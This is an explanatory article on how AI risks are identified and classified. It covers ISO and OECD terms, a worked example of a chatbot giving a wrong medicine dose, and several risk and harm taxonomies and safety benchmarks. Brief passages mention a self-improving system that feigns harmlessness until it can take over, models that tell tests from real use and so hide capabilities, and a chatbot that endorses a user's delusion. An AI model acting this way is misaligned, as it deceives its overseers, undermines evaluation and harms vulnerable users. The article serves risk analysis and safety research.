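# Identifying and Classifying the Risks of AI

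## What it means to identify an AI risk

Risk identification is the part of risk management where people find and describe the ways something could cause harm, before they estimate how likely or severe that harm would be. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) probe their models before release, hospitals and employers examine the systems they plan to use, researchers collect reports of past failures, and expert panels try to anticipate problems that have not yet occurred. Their findings go into lists, classifications and databases, which influence what companies test for and what legislators regulate.

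Most of the vocabulary for identifying AI risks is older than the technology. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 31000, a set of general guidelines on managing risk. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also publish Guide 51, which explains how to address safety when writing standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has defined terms specifically for AI. The three sets of terms overlap but are not identical.

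### One wrong dose, taken apart

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid fever medicine to give a two-year-old. The chatbot confuses milligrams with millilitres and recommends a dose several times too large. The parent gives the child that dose, and the child falls ill. Each term applies to some part of this example.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here, the harm is the child's illness. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the chatbot's tendency to state wrong doses. This hazard would exist even if nobody ever asked about fever medicine. The Guide also distinguishes a hazardous situation from a hazardous event. A hazardous situation exposes somebody to the hazard, as when the parent reads the answer with the bottle in hand. A hazardous event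 can cause harm, as the overdose does here.

The term "risk source" comes from ISO 31000. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), applies it to any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Training text that mixes up units would qualify, as would the lack of a check against a dosing table, or a tired parent who trusts fluent prose. According to the ISO vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, hazards can be risk sources too, but the category also includes things that are not hazards, such as the tired parent.

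Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the wrong dose, these are how many parents ask, how often they receive a dangerous answer and act on it, and how often the label on the bottle or a call to a pharmacist stops the error. Each can change independently, so a chatbot with a constant error rate causes more harm if more parents use it or if they stop calling the pharmacist.

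The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines risk identification as "finding, recognizing and describing risks", and the description has to cover sources, events, causes and possible consequences. By this definition, "Chatbots make mistakes about medicine" is not yet an identified risk. An adequate entry would record that parents who ask a chatbot for doses at home may receive a quantity in the wrong unit, give it, and poison a small child. Numerical estimates can be added at the next stage.

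### Where the standards disagree

The OECD's definitions come from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which is meant to help countries report AI failures in compatible ways. An earlier OECD survey, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), found that nearly every definition of an incident starts from harm, though some jurisdictions prefer "anomaly" to "hazard" or "accident" to "serious incident". The wording also varies among the international bodies.

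| Word | ISO 31000 and its vocabulary | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | OECD, in Perset and Aranda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences |
| Hazard | Source of potential harm | Potential source of harm | Event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident |
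| Harm | No definition | Damage to health, property or the environment | Also covers rights, legal protections, communities and critical infrastructure |
| Incident | No definition in the current edition | No definition | Event or circumstance in which AI leads to actual harm |

The deepest difference is over risk. ISO 31000 covers risks that organisations face, measured against objectives. A developer who follows it narrowly could record the sick child's case as a possible lawsuit. ISO's vocabulary reduces this problem by tying objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, which would include the parent. The wording varies even within ISO. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, quotes an ISO definition that says only "effect of uncertainty", without mentioning objectives.

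"Hazard" causes more practical confusion. Guide 51 defines it as a standing source of danger, while the OECD defines it as an event or circumstance, or a series of them. Perset and Aranda do not follow the OECD's definition strictly, since their clarifications also count AI-related risks, and elements of a system's design, training and operating context, as hazards.

The OECD's wider notion of harm suits AI better than Guide 51's, which was written with physical products in mind. If a chatbot gives sound advice on children's doses in English but poor advice in Bengali, the disparity could count as a violation of rights under the OECD list before any child falls ill. Under Guide 51, there is no harm until a child falls ill.

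Now suppose the parent checks the label and pours the medicine away. Perset and Aranda class such a near miss as a hazard. Under ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the superseded first edition of ISO 31000, an event without consequences could be called an "incident". One incident database could therefore list children who fell ill, and another could list children who escaped harm. Anyone who compares their totals needs to know which definition the compilers of each database used.

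For AI, it makes sense to take the definitions of hazard and risk from product safety, and those of harm and incident from the OECD. Harm is damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment, and a hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so. Risk is the possibility of a harm, described by how likely and how severe it is. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. The standards may still change, since the third edition of ISO's *Risk management* had reached committee draft by March 2026.

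### Identify, analyse, evaluate, treat

Under ISO 31000, an organisation first sets its scope and criteria. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, evaluates the results against the criteria, and treats the risks it will not accept. If the risk is that a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose, the developer would analyse it by sampling dosing questions and counting the dangerous answers, then evaluate it by comparing that count with a limit fixed in advance. For treatment, ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts safer design first, then guards, then information for the user. The developer might make the chatbot look up doses in an official table, or add a filter against implausible quantities, and only then rely on a notice telling parents to ask a pharmacist.

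The names of the stages also vary. In Guide 51, "risk analysis" includes the search for hazards, whereas in ISO 31000 analysis begins after that search. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk assessment into only identification and analysis. A company that reports a risk analysis may therefore have looked for new hazards or only measured the ones it already knew.

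Each stage works on the output of the previous one, so an omission at the start is hard to correct. ISO (2007), a committee draft of the first ISO 31000, called comprehensive identification critical because a missed risk is left out of the analysis. If nobody at the developer thinks of dosing questions, nobody samples them, no limit applies to them and no filter screens for them. More testing will not help if it all concerns other subjects. The omission also distorts the estimate of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. Residual risk can contain unidentified risk, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes, but an estimate built from the list of known risks will not include it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards, and that the public wrongly takes it to mean protected from all hazards.

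Some safeguards work against risks that nobody has identified. The ability to withdraw a model within hours, for example, limits many kinds of harm, though nobody can tell how much unidentified risk it removes. Monitoring after release can also reveal risks that were missed, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the discovery of novel risks as one use of incident reports. But such monitoring is a second attempt at identification, and it may find the risk only after someone has been hurt.

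Identifying risks well means choosing the right ones and describing them at a level of detail that suits analysis. *Risk Identification*, a chapter on the subject, says that failure at this step undermines the whole process, but that trying to list as many risks as possible is also a mistake. "AI may give bad advice" is too vague to measure, while a separate entry for bad advice about each medicine on the market would make the list too long to work through.

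Scope can exclude a risk before the search starts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) deliberately covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies are narrower still. They deal with catastrophic risks, so a fault that poisons one child at a time falls outside them, however diligently a company applies its framework.

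AI companies' written commitments to identify risks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk identification was 16%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would have scored 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and kept to predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what staff do, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to write the benchmark. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, but strict marking is less likely to explain the general lack of a written process for finding new kinds of risk.

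### List, taxonomy, repository, register

A plain list of risks helps people remember what to check. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists risks such as confabulation (a model's confident invention of facts), loss of privacy and breaches of intellectual property. A product team can go through these headings and ask whether each applies, and it matters little if two of them overlap.

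Overlap matters more in a taxonomy, which is a set of defined categories meant for comparison. Two people who classify the same risk should put it in the same category; otherwise they can't count risks or notice that a category is empty. Existing taxonomies differ widely. Of those that Irigoyen and colleagues compare, one sorts systemic risks under thirteen headings, from democracy to warfare, and another includes fairness, task complexity and hardware. The wrong dose would fit awkwardly under "information" in the first and naturally under "reliability" in the second.

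A risk repository is a database for looking up AI risks that other people have already thought of. Its compilers gather risks from many published sources and classify them under a common taxonomy. The AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues, uses one taxonomy for how a risk arises and another for its subject area. Many entries will be irrelevant to any given product, and nobody is obliged to act on them. Repositories differ from incident databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news reports of events.

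An organisation uses a risk register to list its own risks and assign duties for managing them. The entry for the wrong dose would give the risk's estimated likelihood and severity, how it will be treated, a review date and a risk owner, who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to manage it. A company that copies a public repository into its register gets hundreds of entries without owners. If it consults only its register, it will find only the risks its staff already knew about.

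### Why general-purpose models are harder

The maker of a hospital infusion pump can look for hazards by starting from how the pump will be used. Under the procedure in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the maker identifies the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and derives the hazards from these. Nurses use the pump to give a drug at a set rate, so the maker looks for ways this can go wrong, such as the pump delivering several times the right dose.

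This procedure has very little to start from when applied to a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many tasks and go into many products. Where a supplier states no intended use, Guide 51 relies on generally understood patterns of usage, and for a new chatbot those patterns form after release. The difference from ordinary products is one of degree, since ISO/IEC also tells their suppliers to expect people to depart from the intended purpose. The procedure can be easier to apply for the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use. A clinic that has built a dosing assistant for its nurses can follow the Guide almost as the pump's maker does, but the provider that developed the underlying model may never learn that the clinic exists. How much of such use a provider ought to anticipate is partly a legal question, which depends on what was reasonably foreseeable.

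Engineers choose the pump's functions and can list them from its design. A language model instead learns to answer dosing questions from its training data, along with much else that its developers did not specify, so they find out what it can do by trying it. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting abilities as "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Success on hard questions is therefore poor evidence of reliability on easy ones, and a tester who checks rare drug interactions may not think to check units. Abilities also change after the initial training, when developers refine a model or let it use more computing power per answer, so a list of hazards can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from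 real use, which means testers may miss dangerous capabilities.

Older industries filled the gaps in their knowledge largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because capabilities may advance faster than safeguards. Developers could still learn from accidents involving the wrong dose, but this would mean harm to children that their parents would not choose to accept.

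The last difficulty is that errors too rare to show up in most tests can still occur often when many people use a system. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of them asked a dosing question each week and one answer in ten thousand was dangerously wrong, there would be 70 dangerous answers a week. A tester who tried a thousand dosing questions would have slightly less than a one in ten chance of seeing a dangerous answer, and almost every parent would find the chatbot reliable. Perset and Aranda allow for this accumulation by defining a serious incident so that a series of small events can qualify.

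Some effects of AI don't involve a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues include changes in the labour market and in human autonomy among the risks of general-purpose AI, and no single conversation would reveal either. If parents gradually stopped ringing the pharmacist because the chatbot was nearly always right, every transcript might look fine, but they would lose the check that used to catch the rare error.

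## How AI risks are sorted: cause, harm, actor, intent and timing

A developer who has identified the wrong dose as a risk still has to decide where to file it. It could go under child health, faulty training data, unreliable answers or parents who trust chatbots too much. Each heading is reasonable because it describes a different aspect of the risk. People who classify AI risks mostly use five such aspects, or dimensions.

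Suppose a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of medicine for a small child. The cause is what brought the risk about, such as training text that mixes up milligrams and millilitres. The harm covers what damage could follow and who would suffer it, in this case the poisoning of the child. The actor is the person, organisation or system whose decision or action leads to the harm, which could be the chatbot, the company that released it or the parent who poured the medicine. Intent is whether the actor wanted the result, or at least expected it. Timing is the stage at which the risk arises, usually before or after deployment, the point when people start to use the system.

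Two risks can match on one dimension and differ on another. Someone who asks the chatbot for a dose that would injure a child causes the same harm as the mistaken parent, but does so on purpose, so clearer units would not prevent it. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 documents and found that some frameworks described how risks arise while others described the harms that follow. Risks from one kind of framework often did not fit the categories of the other, so their repository has two taxonomies.

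### From eight pathways to three variables

The taxonomy of causes began as a revision of the scheme in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous into a grid of two stages (before and after deployment) and four causes. A system becomes dangerous "on purpose" if, for example, a hacker reverses the sign of its objective, so that a program meant to cure cancer tries to increase the number of cases. It becomes dangerous "by mistake" if its designers leave a bug or choose a bad goal. "Environment" covers unusual events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the hardware, and "independently" covers systems that modify themselves. Yampolskiy admits that most problems would fit several of the eight cells.

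Part of the problem is that the four causes mix two dimensions. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe what people intended, whereas "independently" identifies the AI system as the actor. A self-improving system that pretends to be harmless until it can take over belongs under "independently", but the grid has no place to record that it acted deliberately.

Slattery and colleagues coded a sample of published risks with this grid, looked for themes that did not fit, and revised the categories. After three rounds of this, they had three separate variables. Entity is human, AI or other, depending on whose decision or action causes the risk. Intent is intentional if the risk comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if the outcome is unexpected, and other if the source is unclear about this. Timing is pre-deployment, post-deployment or other. The risk of a person using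 a language model to write fake news for political gain is now classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. The deceptive system is classified the same way, except that its entity is AI.

The meaning of timing also changed: Yampolskiy recorded when a system became dangerous, whereas Slattery and colleagues record when the risk occurs. A chatbot that learned the wrong units in training is already dangerous before its release, but it can't poison a child with a wrong dose until afterwards. Yampolskiy's definition therefore classes the wrong dose as pre-deployment, while a coder using the newer definition could well choose post-deployment. Slattery and colleagues concede that splitting risks this way is a simplification, since developers now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles.

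### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both views focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives around it and how existing incentives shape the technology. They gave the example of European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

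The three views lead to different remedies. Governments and developers can restrict access or punish offenders to reduce misuse, and engineers can make systems more robust to reduce accidents. If the causes are structural, replacing one malicious user or careless engineer would leave the risk about the same. Legislatures, regulators and courts then have to change the incentives, but no common authority can change them between countries.

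Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure to complement the other two views, and it works poorly as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, illustrates the problem. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, link the death to a model that struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

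Both accounts can be true because they concern different steps in the same chain of events. A company that read only the first account would improve its vision model, while a regulator that read the second would want rules on which safety systems a company may disable during road tests.

### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort risks by who is accountable. It covers only harm on the scale of a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the risk is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market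 within minutes.

If there is such a group, the next question is what the group expected. The risk is Type 2, "bigger than expected", if the group expected no major effect on society, and Type 3, "worse than expected", if it expected a major effect but no substantial danger. The risk is Type 4, wilful indifference, if the group anticipated harm without intending it. Intended harm is Type 5 if the creators are criminals and Type 6 if they act for a state.

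Critch and Russell consider Yampolskiy's grid incomplete because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. When several systems with different purposes interact, there may be no single intention to classify.

The schemes also differ on what counts as intentional. Suppose a company knows that its chatbot will sometimes recommend dangerous doses but releases it anyway for the revenue. On a literal reading of Slattery and colleagues, the harm is intentional because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Critch and Russell would call it Type 4 if it were widespread. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, but counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. A statistic on how much AI harm is intentional therefore depends heavily on how it classifies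 cases where a company knew of the danger and went ahead.

The labels also differ in whether they suggest someone is to blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. But "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

### What makes something an AI harm

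Hoffmann and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, developed a framework that starts from the harm. It has four elements: an entity that experiences harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. An event is harm that happened, and an issue is harm that could reasonably happen. "Entity" means the victim in this framework but the cause in the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, so anyone merging data from the two needs to label these fields differently.

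The direct link is the hardest requirement to meet. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm would not have occurred without its behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase include the Uber crash but exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right about the disabled emergency brake in the Uber crash, the two cases are more alike than this classification suggests.

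The framework also separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost money, from intangible harm, such as psychological damage or a violation of rights. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

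Hoffmann later drew on more than 200 incidents to describe how harm comes about. Intentional harm can come from systems designed to do damage, misuse and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm can come from AI failures, failures of human oversight and the use of a working system in a setting where it does damage, which Hoffmann calls integration harm. For example, Amazon's search and recommendation algorithms promoted anti-vaccine products while working normally to show customers popular and relevant items.

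### Trees and facets

Critch and Russell's scheme is a tree, in which each risk follows one path to one place. Slattery and colleagues use three facets, variables that a coder records separately for every risk. Each has three options, which allows 27 combinations. A tree suits an organisation that wants to assign each risk to exactly one team, while facets suit researchers who want to search or count risks, for instance to find all unintentional risks that arise before deployment. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three taxonomies applied to one collection of incidents, with separate fields for attributes such as sector, technical failure and intent.

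*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks by seven facets. Intent and entity resemble those of Slattery and colleagues. Competency is whether a model does something unwanted successfully or fails at something it was meant to do. Polarity is whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm. Linearity is whether the harm follows a direct chain or involves feedback and cascades. Reach is whether the harm stays with those directly involved or falls on outsiders. Order separates direct effects, such as mass unemployment, from their consequences, such as political instability.

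Chin links these values to countermeasures. Intentional risks need customer checks and stronger security, while non-linear risks need methods that engineers developed for complex systems. Planners facing an unfamiliar risk can then borrow measures used for risks with a similar profile.

One of Chin's six catastrophic risks is a gradual loss of human control. The idea draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risks, which strike abruptly, and accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Chin codes this risk inconsistently, listing its competency and order as variable in the discussion but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin also codes the reach of biological and nuclear weapons as internalised, which is hard to reconcile with the deaths of bystanders. Using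 seven facets makes such problems easy to spot, but a coder can make a mistake on any of them.

### Can categories be exclusive and exhaustive?

Ideally, every risk would fit exactly one category. In logic this is easy, because a yes-or-no question divides everything into two groups that do not overlap. Critch and Russell borrowed the idea from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. They also point out that an exhaustive classification can be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

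The decision tree is sensible but can be hard to apply. Separating Type 3 from Type 4 requires knowing what a company expected, which outsiders rarely know. The order of the questions also affects the result. Suppose someone builds an image tool to torment a few classmates, and it spreads to millions of users. The creator intended harm but expected no major effect on society, so a classifier would assign the case to Type 2, which also covers accidental leaks, before reaching the question about intent.

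Slattery and colleagues made their causal taxonomy exhaustive by adding an "other" category to each variable. That category holds about a fifth of the coded risks for entity, 30% for intent and a quarter for timing. For entity, it combines risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI with risks whose source document left the cause unclear, although only the first group is a finding about the risks themselves. Their categories of harm overlap, as they acknowledge. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both misinformation and malicious use, so coders had to choose the more relevant one. Nobody has yet formally tested whether independent users would make the same choices.

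### Three hard cases

The table applies each scheme's definitions to three invented cases and gives alternatives where the answer depends on further facts. In the first, a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, and the chatbot agrees. In the second, a company hears that a rival is about to launch, cuts its safety testing short and releases a faulty model. In the third, thousands of people use AI to write reviews, condolences and local news, all of it accurate, until readers stop believing that any text comes from a person who meant it.

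| Scheme | Endorsed delusion | Rushed release | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before or after deployment | By mistake, before deployment | No clear cell |
| Slattery and colleagues: causes | AI or other; unintentional; post-deployment | Human; intent depends on what the company expected; pre-deployment | Human or other; unintentional; post-deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues: harms | Overreliance and unsafe use | Competitive dynamics | Pollution of the information ecosystem |
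| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Accident with structural causes | Structure |
| Critch and Russell | Outside the scheme unless widespread; then Type 3 or 4 | If widespread, Type 3 or 4 for one company; Type 1 for the race | Type 1 |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Intangible harm, if the direct link holds | Harm issue until the fault hurts someone | No direct link to any one system |
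| Hoffmann | AI failure or integration harm | AI failure, once harm occurs | Outside the scheme |
| Chin | Unintentional, single-agent, first-order | Unintentional, multi-agent, non-linear | Unintentional, multi-agent, non-linear |

If the delusion is an accident, the developer should retrain the chatbot to disagree when it ought to. If it is overreliance, warning users and their families looks more useful. Type 4, for which Critch and Russell give mental illness as an example, calls for outside intervention, because a company that profits from its current strategy may not change it voluntarily. It is also difficult to establish a direct link between the chatbot and the man's decline, because he held his belief before he opened the chatbot and might have got worse without it.

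Yampolskiy's grid and Hoffmann's category of AI failure both trace the rushed release to the company and its testing. Neither includes pressure from the rival as a cause, since "environment" in the grid refers to cosmic rays rather than markets. Yet if any company in that position would have cut its tests, better engineers at this one would only delay the problem. The structural view is more convincing here, and under it the main task falls to a regulator who can hold all the competitors to the same tests.

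The schemes differ most on the synthetic texts. Critch and Russell have a type for harm without a responsible party, and they want institutions that can monitor interactions among many systems. Chin's facets describe the case adequately. It also resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, though loss of trust alone is far from an existential catastrophe. The CSET framework may record no harm, because trust would still decline without any one text or model, and so no single system passes the test of a direct link. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has a category for epistemic harm, meaning damage to what people know and believe. But it rates incidents one at a time and does not capture diffuse harm that builds up across many events, so a low count in such a database is not evidence that trust is safe.

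Even the category that seems closest, pollution of the information ecosystem, fits these texts badly. Slattery and colleagues describe it in terms of personalised misinformation, but the texts are true.

### Risk, mechanism and cause

The schemes in the table disagree partly because they classify different things. The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues lists "competitive dynamics" among the harms, but competition is a cause, because it hurts people only when it leads to something else, such as an untested model.

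Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that most taxonomies confuse risks with their causes and with the ways they show themselves, which they call mechanisms. One of their risks is that an AI system gives members of a protected group systematically worse outcomes. It may show itself as a service that works less well for some groups or that people with disabilities can't use, and unrepresentative training data may be the cause. They compare this to medicine, where doctors distinguish a disease from its symptoms. (Hoffmann also uses the word "mechanism", but for the route by which AI leads to harm.)

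The distinction is hard to maintain, even for its advocates. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list unrepresentative training data as a cause but "dataset bias" as a mechanism, although the two are nearly the same thing. The distinction is still useful because auditors need to know what to measure, where to look and what to fix. In their taxonomy, the leakage of personal data is one risk with several mechanisms. For example, a model may reveal details that somebody entered during use, or reproduce details memorised from its training data. Separating these mechanisms gives auditors a reason to set a different limit for each. The taxonomy grades memorisation more strictly because the people affected do not know they are exposed. Memorisation receives the worst severity score from a leak rate of 30%, compared with 60% for details entered during use.

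When a chatbot gives the wrong dose, the risk is that a child is poisoned. One cause is mixed-up units in the training text, which could lead the chatbot to give the right number in the wrong unit. The chatbot could also calculate the dose for the wrong body weight. A developer who files the risk under "unit errors" may clean the training text and retest the units but never check whether the chatbot uses the right body weight.

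## Harm taxonomies for language models and generative AI

Since 2021, researchers, public bodies and companies have drawn up taxonomies of the harms that language models and AI that generates images, sound or video can cause. They worked from different material and wrote for different readers, so their lists vary in length and in what they leave out. A few now form the basis of tests with published scores, which gives developers a reason to work on the harms the tests cover.

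### What the lists are made from

Several later lists build on Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. A large group of researchers from several disciplines collected potential risks from a wide range of sources, so that developers could deal with foreseeable problems in advance. They described 21 risks in six areas. In the 2022 version, which Slattery and colleagues used as the starting point for their own taxonomy of harms, the areas are:

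- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as misplaced trust
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

The 2022 version also marks each risk as observed or anticipated.

In 2023 Weidinger and other researchers proposed evaluating generative AI at three layers. If a chatbot gives parents wrong medicine doses, a tester at the capability layer counts the errors. At the human interaction layer, the tester studies whether parents believe the answers and act on them. At the system layer, the tester studies wider effects, such as whether families stop calling pharmacists.

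Renee Shelby and colleagues, also in 2023, reviewed computing research on algorithmic systems of all kinds. They called the harms sociotechnical because they arise from both a technology and the social conditions in which people use it. Their taxonomy has five main types. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes, and allocative harms include the unfair refusal of a loan or a job. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups. Interpersonal harms include harassment, and harms to social systems include damage to elections.

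The AIAAIC taxonomy is for the general public, whereas most others are for specialists. It grew out of a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository held more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media, and that the taxonomy had nine categories of harm with 69 sub-categories.

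NIST AI 600-1, the 2024 generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives organisations a list of twelve risks and suggests actions for managing them. Five concern what a model produces: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation; violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; and harmful bias. Five more are data privacy, information integrity, information security, intellectual property and environmental impact. The last two are "human-AI configuration", which includes overreliance, and problems with third-party components.

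### Categories taken from policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) starts from eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line, extracted each risk named in the policies, and merged risks that differed only in wording. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented categories.

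OpenAI's usage policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited unlicensed practice of the same professions and of accounting. The researchers recorded the shared professions as common categories and accounting as a separate one. They then grouped 314 specific risks into 45 categories, those into 16 broader ones, and those into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

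The list of 314 risks is less varied than its length suggests. For privacy, the researchers paired each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, which produced 72 entries. They paired discriminatory acts with protected characteristics in the same way to get another 60, so privacy and discrimination account for 132 of the 314 risks.

A taxonomy built this way can contain only risks that appear in a policy. No company in the collection prohibited uses of AI that disempower workers. That category came solely from a 2023 White House executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The taxonomy also includes rules that many people would not regard as protection from harm. Chinese policies prohibit "subverting state power", and AIR 2024 describes the enforcement of such rules as censorship. A company whose policy matches more of the categories is therefore not necessarily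 safer.

### One harm under four names

Non-consensual sexual imagery includes intimate photographs shared without permission and fake nudes made with an image generator. Four of the taxonomies cover it differently. The fourth is the hazard list behind AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) introduced by Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025).

| Taxonomy | Name | Level | Scope |
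|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Technology-facilitated violence | Sub-type of interpersonal harm | Use of a system for harassment or violence |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | One of twelve risks | Easier production of and access to abusive imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material |
| AIR 2024 | Non-consensual nudity | Third of four levels, under sexual content | Uses of AI that a policy prohibits |
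| AILuminate, in Ghosh and colleagues | No category of its own | An example under sex-related crimes | Text that enables, encourages or endorses sharing intimate content without consent |

These differences affect who would deal with the problem. If a company assigned one team to each NIST risk, the same team would handle fake nudes of adults and of children. AILuminate grades child sexual exploitation as a separate category. Shelby and colleagues group fake nudes with other forms of abuse, which suits a team that supports victims, because an abusive former partner may use several of these forms.

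Stability AI, which develops image generators, was the only company in the AIR 2024 collection to name non-consensual nudity specifically. Companies that offered only text models had less reason to mention it. Every company's ban on harassment would still cover it, but a general ban gives testers less guidance on what to look for.

AILuminate version 1.0 covers less than its label suggests because it tests only text. A chatbot fails if it explains how to spread an ex-partner's photographs, but the benchmark does not test whether image generators produce fake nudes. MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium that runs AILuminate, has also piloted 774 prompts for image generators, 486 of them designed to elicit sexually explicit content. Even these prompts cannot reliably test for non-consensual images, because a judge can see that a picture is explicit but usually cannot tell whether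 the person in it agreed.

### How a category becomes a grade

Medical advice is an example of how a harm category is turned into a score. The process begins with a usage policy, such as OpenAI's or Google's, which sets out what customers may not do and gives the company grounds to act against those who do it. Somebody then has to write test prompts to find out how the model responds when a parent asks about a dose, because the policy does not show this.

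*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) does this for the AIR 2024 categories. MLCommons made a first attempt at its own benchmark the same year. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) defined 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven, with 43,090 prompts that they generated from templates. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reported. Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to use this version to assess any system's safety.

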